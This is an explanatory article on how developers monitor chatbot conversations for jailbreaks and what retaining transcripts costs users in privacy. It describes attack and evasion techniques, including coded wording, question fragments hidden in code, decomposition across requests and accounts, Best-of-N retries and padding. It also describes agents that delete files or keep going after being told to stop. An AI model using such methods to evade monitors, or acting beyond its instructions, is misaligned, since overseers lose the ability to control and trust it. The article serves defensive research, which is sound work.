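# Monitoring chatbot conversations for jailbreaks, and the privacy cost of giving developers the transcripts

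## What is a jailbreak, and where can a conversation be monitored for one?

Jailbreak monitoring is the automated checking of conversations with a language model for signs that someone has got the model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Their developers, the companies that trained the models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers monitor conversations because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Monitoring reduces users' privacy because software has to read a conversation to check it, and some checks work only if somebody keeps the text for days or weeks.

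### Prompts, replies and transcripts

The text that a person or a program sends to a model is a prompt, and the text that comes back is a reply. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI, user messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Tool messages give the model the results of a web search, a piece of code or another program it has run. Developer messages come from a business that builds a product on the model, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. Such a business is a deployer, but the Model Spec calls it a "developer", which can be confused with the company that trained the model.

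A transcript is the full text of a conversation: the user's messages, the model's replies, and any tool calls and results. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools one after another, may open emails, files and web pages, and their contents then become part of the transcript. Some of that text will be about people who have never used a chatbot.

### How a developer limits a model

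Developers set many of a model's limits during training. After the model has learned from large amounts of internet text, the developer trains it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, which steers it away from harmful output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts both this training and the system prompt as technical restrictions on a model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text.

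Instructions from different parties can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's system-level instructions, then the deployer's, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. Text inside a tool result has no authority by default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses two requests to show how a fixed rule differs from a default. A user who asks for help making a bomb is asking for something prohibited by a fixed rule, which neither users nor deployers can override, so if the model gives instructions, something has gone wrong. A user who asks the model to "roast" them (insult them for fun) overrides a default against abuse, so the insults that follow are ordinary use.

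OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training cannot cover every situation in real use, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases. Developers therefore use a monitor, an automated system separate from the model's own refusals that reads a conversation and scores it for misuse. Many monitors are classifiers, models trained to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless.

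### Jailbreaks and what resembles them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. It may be a single message or a long series, and may use role play, disguise or repetition. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many different requests, as the greatest concern. Jailbreaking often makes the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, some methods cut a model's score from 74% to as low as 32%, though the loss varied widely by method.

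A failed jailbreak attempt can look exactly like a successful one until the last reply. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses this similarity to test monitors. It takes 548 harmful conversations and creates three variants of each, which follow the original up to a chosen point and then end in a refusal. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell these failures from successes. It can still detect the attempt, which may matter if the same person tries again.

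People can misuse a chatbot without jailbreaking it. For example, a fraudster can ask for a friendly email about an unpaid invoice and send it to a thousand people who owe nothing. The model breaks no rule by writing the email, and the harm comes from what the fraudster does with it. A decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, is a borderline case between this kind of misuse and a jailbreak.

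Prompt injection has a different culprit. Here an outsider plants an instruction in a web page, an email or some other text that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. The user is usually the victim. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. (NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for some attacks by the user, so the two literatures overlap in their vocabulary.)

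The distinction affects what a monitor should read. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. The harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored, so content alone did little to distinguish them from the harmful ones. A language model wrote the endings of all these transcripts, and real traffic may well be messier.

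An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI groups this with hidden web instructions because in both cases the model pursues the wrong goal. They are separate problems for a monitor, because the desktop case contains no hostile text, only an action the user did not want.

### Signs that a monitor can look for

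No single sign settles the matter. The main ones are these:

- Forbidden content in a reply, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. This is the most direct evidence, because it shows that the model complied.
- Compliance after a refusal. The model turns a request down, the user rewords it, and the model answers. People also reword requests for innocent reasons, for instance to explain that they are nurses asking about an overdose, so the sign is weak by itself.
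- Many near-identical requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic's name for models whose capabilities bring extra rules) describes "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A business that runs the same template over a thousand customer records produces a similar pattern.
- Coded wording. In tests at Anthropic, attackers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The reply looked harmless until a classifier read it together with the prompt that had set up the code.
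- Patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text, from which a small classifier called a probe can estimate whether the content is harmful.

A monitor needs different amounts of text to detect these signs. A forbidden reply can show in one exchange, and detecting a code usually takes both the user's message and the model's reply. Only a party that can compare many requests, perhaps from several accounts, can see that some are nearly identical. Activations are not in the transcript, and the computer that runs the model normally discards them after use. A probe therefore has to read them while the model is running, and only the party that runs the model can install one.

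### During the conversation or afterwards

Live monitoring checks a conversation while it is running and can stop a reply. After-the-fact review searches and examines stored transcripts once the conversation is over. Either can produce a flag, a signal that a conversation needs blocking or a closer look. A flag may lead to human review, in which a person reads the transcript. Microsoft runs both kinds of monitoring on the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, Foundry. One system filters prompts and replies in real time. Another looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review. AI models review the sample by default, and people review it where necessary.

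The timing of a flag matters most with agents, because they can take irreversible actions. In one test transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and at message 68 mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 25 could have prevented the theft. By message 71 it is too late for the victim, though a reviewer might still use a flag to close the attacker's account or spot the next attempt.

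Reviewing conversations after the fact generally depends on retention, which means keeping prompts and replies after the model has answered. A model does not need retention to work. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that no prompt or reply is stored in the model itself. Storage happens in other systems, which someone has to decide to run. For example, when a business uses OpenAI's models through the API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, replies and their classifier scores.

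### The path of a message

When a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot, the shop, as deployer, receives the message before any model does. It can read the message, store it under its own policy and block the customer. It also adds instructions that the customer normally does not see. Often only the shop can tell one customer from another. OpenAI points out that the model cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the deployer. A company that receives the message later may therefore be able to cut off the shop but not the customer responsible.

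Employers may also read their employees' work conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI gives business and university customers access to logs and metadata from their own ChatGPT workspaces, for use with security software and legal discovery tools.

From the shop the message goes either straight to the developer or to a cloud provider that hosts the developer's model, in which case the developer may never see it. Models on Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, run in accounts that belong to the Bedrock team and that model developers cannot access. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. AWS staff may read flagged Fable conversations, and AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not answer its questions. For OpenAI models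 on Microsoft's Foundry, authorized Microsoft employees can read flagged text, but OpenAI cannot.

These arrangements can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, InfoQ (2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted to use it had to agree to send their prompts and its replies to Anthropic, to be stored for 30 days with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that setting as a legacy option and states that AWS does not share customers' content with model developers. It can also be hard to tell from a product's name who processes the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider processes it on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

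If the message reaches the developer, the developer's systems hold the conversation while the model writes its reply. The developer can block the reply, store the text and suspend the sender's account. Anthropic must retain transcripts of conversations with Covered Models. It reports that staff cannot read these transcripts by default, that a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access. ChatGPT and the Claude app have no separate deployer because their developers run them directly. Anthropic already retains conversations on its consumer plans.

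### Zero data retention

Businesses with confidential material often ask for zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the developer will not keep their prompts and the replies after processing a request, with narrow exceptions. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep text for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, and may keep text where the law requires it. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them.

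Zero data retention (ZDR) limits storage but still allows live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still run on all traffic from customers who are granted ZDR on those models as a temporary exception to 30-day retention. The developer does lose most of its ability to go back and compare one request with others. Customers then take on part of the work. OpenAI, for example, makes businesses with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

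### Models on the user's own machine

For some models, developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A person with a suitable computer can then run the model without contacting the developer. Unless other software sends them elsewhere, the prompts and replies stay on that machine, and the developer has nothing to monitor. The user can also alter the weights, and NIST notes that further training can remove a model's refusals, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

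Running an open-weight model on a rented server is a mixed case, because the cloud provider still processes the text. AWS retains flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for 30 days, but exempts the open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

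## Why is a single message often not enough to reveal a jailbreak?

Some jailbreaks look harmless in any single message, so a monitor has to read more than one message to recognize them. Monitors can read a single message, one exchange (a prompt and its reply), a whole conversation, or many conversations, which may come from different accounts.

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it misses | Text it needs, and for how long |
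|---|---|---|---|
| One message | An openly harmful request or reply | Code words explained elsewhere; requests that do harm only in combination | That message, until the monitor has scored it |
| One exchange | A reply that is harmful only in light of its prompt | A code or a plan that the user builds up over several turns | The prompt and the reply, until the monitor has scored them |
| A whole conversation | A harmful goal split across turns; compliance after a refusal | The same goal split across separate conversations | All earlier turns, until the conversation ends |
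| Many conversations or accounts | Repeated variations of one prompt; tasks spread over accounts | Activity that the developer cannot link or group together | Some record of earlier requests, for days or weeks; it may be text, counts, hashes or scores |

A developer can monitor whole conversations instead of single messages without keeping any extra data. A language model reads the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so the earlier turns are already on the server and a live monitor can read them too. To compare separate conversations, though, the developer has to keep some record of those that have ended.

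### The "food flavorings" code

When attackers in Anthropic's tests used "food flavorings" as a code for chemical reagents, a monitor that read only the reply would have seen text that could pass for cooking advice. Anthropic's first classifiers scored prompts and replies separately, so the one that checked replies could not decode the term. Anthropic then switched to a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, which cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half.

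A monitor can detect a coded jailbreak from one exchange if the code and the coded reply both appear in it. But a user could set up the code in the first message and ask the harmful question in the tenth. The tenth exchange would then seem to be only about flavorings, and the monitor would need to read the conversation from the beginning.

### Harmful goals split into harmless requests

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into plainly worded requests that plenty of honest people also make. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of these questions is about how to build a bomb, so a model could answer each one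 without breaking a rule.

The same paper measures how much an attacker can gain this way, using 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. When the researchers asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, the questions directly, it answered about 1% correctly, mainly because it refused to answer. They then had a weak model without safeguards break each question into innocent-looking parts, send those to GPT-5 and combine the answers. This raised the score to between 45% and 51%, though guessing would account for some of the correct answers.

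Checking the parts one at a time did little to expose the attack. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts, little better than guessing, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. After further training on examples of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. The test was hard because the harmless prompts were parts of permitted questions on similar subjects. It was also relevant, because a monitor might wrongly flag a biologist who asks such questions routinely.

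Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, proposed a monitor that judges each new request together with all the earlier ones. A request to list a company's staff may look innocent on its own, but much less so after requests to copy the company's login page and write an urgent email.

Chen and colleagues' dataset contains 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks, already split into requests. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. A monitor gets credit if it flags the task at or before that request. The researchers also mixed random harmless requests in with the harmful ones, which made the attacks harder to recognize.

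Pramod and colleagues turned these tasks into full agent transcripts and ran Chen's monitoring prompts on them. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the simplest prompt flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts (AUC 0.945). They also compared two monitors of their own that used the same underlying model. The one that read only the current message flagged 78% (AUC 0.904), and the one that read the whole conversation flagged 96% (AUC 0.960).

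The single-message monitor did much better here than Llama Guard did in the earlier test. One likely reason is that it read the agent's messages, which often state what the agent is about to do, while Llama Guard read only the attacker's questions. How much a monitor gains from reading the whole conversation therefore depends on how much the agent's messages reveal.

An attacker can also spread the requests over several conversations. Brown and Sabbaghi's team tested two ways of tracking a user over time. A monitor that kept only the most recent prompts failed once the attacker added enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out of range. The researchers then kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history of up to 400 and had a language model read them together. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose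 only from 0.76 to 0.79, and heavy padding with harmless questions still caused many more false positives.

This method stores far less than a full history, but it keeps every user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, even if the user is innocent. These may well include the questions about drugs, illness or crime that the user would least like a company to keep.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random and small changes in wording can affect the result. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.001, a single try almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a hundred tries and about 63% in a thousand.

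A classifier that checks each reply lowers p, the chance that a single try succeeds, but an attacker can make up for that with more tries. If the classifier blocks 99% of the replies that would have been successful jailbreaks, p falls to 0.00001 and a thousand tries have only a 1% chance of success. With 100,000 tries, the chance is back to 63%.

The formula is a simplification, because some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance of working per try and the other nine never work. The average chance is still 0.001, but a thousand tries at each would succeed for only one request in ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* accounts for these differences by drawing p from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The success rate after N tries is then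 roughly 1 − cN^(−α), where c and α depend on how the chances vary between requests. It keeps rising with N, but more slowly in the long run than under the simple formula. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found this kind of steady rise on models from 2024.

A per-request monitor scores each of the thousand tries separately, so it may raise no flags if every variation falls just below the threshold. A cross-request monitor has a record of one account sending a thousand nearly identical prompts, almost all of which the model refused. If the developer suspends the account after 50 tries, the attacker has had only about a 5% chance of success. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts and make 50 tries from each is back to a 63% chance.

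### Attacks spread over many accounts

Attackers have already split work across separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. A program outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking login details. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

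Their paper proposes a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system also converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar topics, and uses it to group the request with related ones from any account. If a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, or a new request scores highly by itself, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

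The researchers tested the cross-account monitor on simulated traffic containing cyberattacks split among several agents. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read one context at a time caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught between 81% and 87% and the single-context monitor caught 75%, at false-positive rates of around 3%. The improvement is useful but modest, and both monitors caught a smaller share of attacks when more of the traffic was harmless. On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

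The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, a result its designers had not expected. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attempts to get past it. They tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak, even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, more text raised the flag rate only up to several thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes).

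Comparing accounts cannot always expose an attacker, even with better classifiers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request history alone cannot distinguish an attacker from ordinary users if the service cannot link the attacker's accounts and ordinary users also ask the same questions through new accounts. A developer could check users' identities, but would have to collect more personal information to do so.

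### The developers' case for comparing requests

When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its Covered Models in June 2026, it argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its examples included repeated variations of a prompt and larger operations such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which criminals steal data and demand money not to release it.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) listed similar problems: people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate several accounts or present a threat as routine research. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately, and the company said that some serious risks may be visible only when its systems consider several interactions together. It also gave the example of an agent that continues after the user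 tells it to stop. A monitor that reads the whole conversation should be able to catch that without comparing users.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, concluded that analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts. Anthropic reported "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. It said some cases involved passwords or access keys stolen from legitimate business customers. A thief who uses these looks to the developer like a trusted company.

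Both companies sell the models, so they have an interest in presenting their storage rules as necessary. Neither company said in its announcement how many attacks a per-request monitor missed. But they agree that requests need to be compared, even though they were competing for customers who dislike data retention, and the published experiments also support this.

### Which attacks require stored text?

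The experiments are weaker evidence that a developer must keep everyone's full text. To catch repeated attempts, it may be enough to count how many of an account's requests the model refused in the past day, and suspend the account when the count gets too high. This would rarely suspend a business that sends the same template many times, because the model would refuse few of its prompts.

A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text, could show that the prompts are similar without keeping their wording. An ordinary hash changes completely if the attacker changes one letter, so the developer would need one that gives similar results for similar inputs. Researchers have built such systems to detect repeated attacks on image classifiers, as Brown and colleagues note in their 2025 review of earlier work. Text may be harder, since an attacker can reword a prompt entirely while asking for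 the same thing. Embeddings work better on reworded prompts, but they also reveal more about the subject of the text.

Signs of stolen credentials may show up in account records before anyone looks at a prompt. A sudden jump in traffic, a login from a new country or activity at unusual hours would be reason to contact the customer. A careful thief could imitate the customer's normal volume and hours, and then a change in the subject of the requests might be the only clue. The developer could detect that change from stored topic labels or embeddings, though perhaps less reliably than from the text.

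A developer can link coordinated accounts without reading their messages if the accounts share a payment card or a network address, or send requests in a regular pattern. Otherwise, it has to compare what the accounts are asking for. Embeddings can find groups of similar requests, but they cannot show whether a group consists of one attacker or fifty students with the same assignment.

The case for keeping text is strongest for decomposition attacks, because the attacker writes each request to get a low score. Summed scores can indicate which requests deserve attention, and the 2026 system from Brown and colleagues uses them this way. But in both that system and the 30-prompt method, a language model makes the final decision by reading the stored prompts. Both designs keep a selection of suspicious text, much less than a complete log of everyone's conversations.

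Transcripts also help developers investigate flags. An attacker and a company that uses the model to sort abusive messages could both produce 500 refusals, but a person could quickly tell them apart by reading a few of the prompts. Anthropic similarly says that human review can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. A developer that kept only counts and scores also couldn't search past conversations for a jailbreak it learned about later.

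How long the record has to last depends on the attack. An automated series of a thousand tries might be over within an hour, while an espionage campaign can continue for weeks. Anthropic's September announcement says detection requires keeping data for "a meaningful period of time", but doesn't estimate how much misuse would go undetected if data were kept for less than 30 days.

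## How do monitors catch a jailbreak while the conversation is running?

A live monitor scores the user's prompt before the model answers, the reply as the model writes it, or both. It runs on every request, so its cost matters almost as much as its accuracy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking all traffic with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore run a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one on a small part of it.

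*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic built one such system, a set of classifiers meant to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers added one component at a time and paid people to attack each version.

### The first generation

Anthropic introduced its original Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from these rules and used them to train two classifiers, one to check the prompt and the other to check the reply as the model generated it.

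Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7%. On 5,000 random conversations from the Claude app, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

Later attackers exploited the use of separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The "food flavorings" code got past the reply classifier, which read only replies. Other attackers got past the prompt classifier by splitting a harmful question into fragments and scattering them through a long piece of computer code. They had the model reassemble the question and answer it, sometimes with extra characters between the letters to disguise the reply.

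### Reading the reply in context

The new system replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it reads the new tokens in batches and updates its score, and the system can cut the reply off as soon as the score passes a threshold. The classifier saves its computations on the earlier text, so it does not reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

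Checking the model's reply also helps when a question is scattered in fragments. A prompt classifier may not recognize the fragments, but the model often reassembles them at the start of its reply, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

Anthropic needed no special training for the change, because its existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges. But that classifier was larger than the small model that used to check replies, and it now had to read every reply, so monitoring took 50% more compute than before.

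### Two stages and what they cost

Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade to reduce the compute they need. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they only trigger a second check, which the user never notices.

The added cost of a cascade is

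total = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, f is the share of traffic that it passes on, and c₂ is what the expensive classifier would cost if it read everything. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the cheap classifier adds 0.1% to the computation and passes on 5% of traffic, and the expensive one adds 20% on that traffic. The total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%. Without the cheap classifier it would be 20%. If the cheap classifier became more cautious and passed on 10%, the total would rise to 2.1%.

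In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier was a language model that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier. The first used about a third as much compute as the second would on the same traffic. The cascade therefore used about 33% + 10% = 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. About 77% of the cascade's compute went to the first classifier, so the next saving had to come from there.

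A cascade can also lose recall, because the second, more compute-intensive classifier only checks what the first one flags. If the first classifier flagged 98% of jailbreaks and the second caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93%. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

### The probe

The final version replaces the cheap language model with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. At each token the probe calculates

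score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. The list w has one weight for each activation, learned in training, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The number b, also learned, shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

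Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training conversation has a single label. A conversation that begins with small talk and ends with weapon instructions is labelled harmful throughout, even though a harmless conversation can open the same way. Ordinary training would push the probe's scores on such openings towards 0.5. Anthropic instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a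 flag.

The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges from testers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason not to let it block replies by itself.

### Combining the scores

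When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange and produces a score of its own. The system then combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a score before the sigmoid, so it can be negative (probably harmless) or positive (probably harmful). Suppose the probe gives 2, an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3, a 5% probability. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. Whether the system blocks the reply depends on the threshold Anthropic has set.

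Averaging the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two language-model classifiers agreed more closely, so combining them helped less.

### How Anthropic tested the system

Anthropic used red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It gave the testers eight questions about weapons, asked for one jailbreaking method that would work on all of them, and offered rewards of up to $35,000. A language model graded the replies against a list of key details. A reply counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the reply from a model without safeguards. A method that worked on six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

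| System | Cost relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Of these, methods that answered all eight questions | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

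Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Some of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, not from the cascade or the probe.

The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on security. One success in 198,000 attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the final system were as easy to break as the old design, chance would produce a result at least this good about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, and the classifiers guarded different versions of Claude.

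Paid testers found no method of getting answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the reward programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. A well-funded attacker might find one for the final system too.

The refusal figures come from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system in the background on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. However, its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop came from something other than the new architecture.

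### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind researchers developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's system, the probes in the study read only what the user sends, so they cannot catch a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful reply. They also use activations from a single middle layer of the model.

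Long prompts were the main difficulty. A prompt to Gemini can run to about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in it. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so one harmful request barely raises the result. Kramár and colleagues averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

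The table compares the simple and improved probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model the researchers instructed to act as a classifier.

| Result | Simple averaging probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks built up over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
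| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Flagged harmless questions about security | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The improved probe was better than Flash at some tasks and much worse at others. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, Google's probe missed twice as many as Flash did. Reading activations is therefore not enough on its own to catch disguised attacks, although Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker cannot easily manipulate a model's internal activations. Anthropic's probe may hold up better because it uses every layer and also follows the reply.

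Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one, and leaves the rest for Flash to decide. When the probe left about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error score than either did alone, on a measure that penalized false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. When the probe left fewer prompts to Flash, the combination still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

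### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes an earlier monitor for biological risks that first uses a fast classifier to check whether content is related to biology. Only related content goes on to a second check, which takes more compute. Anthropic's probe looks for harm from the start.

A topic filter is simple and does not need to distinguish a student from a terrorist. But it sends many innocent biology conversations to the more expensive monitor, and an attacker who disguises the topic may get past the filter altogether.

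The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a layered monitor for OpenAI's current flagship that covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks. It checks relevant prompts and replies, sends higher-risk cyber content for deeper review, and blocks replies that break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which it introduced with the GPT-5.6 models. If the activations suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. Like Anthropic's probe, these classifiers do not depend on wording alone, which may help them catch disguised topics.

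According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses more cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and the monitors take in more context for those users. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result reflects the model's own training and does not measure how many of the remaining jailbreaks the monitors would catch.

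A separate monitor looks for agents that go beyond what the user asked, for example by transferring sensitive data or deleting files. It reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The monitor runs alongside the agent without pausing it at each step, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI warns. The activation classifiers hold back the reply during the check, which is safer but makes the user wait.

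### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the request before the model answers, or to stop the reply partway through. According to Anthropic, a business that uses Claude through the API then receives a message with the stop reason "refusal". The message has the status code for a successful request, so the business's software has to check the stop reason to detect the block.

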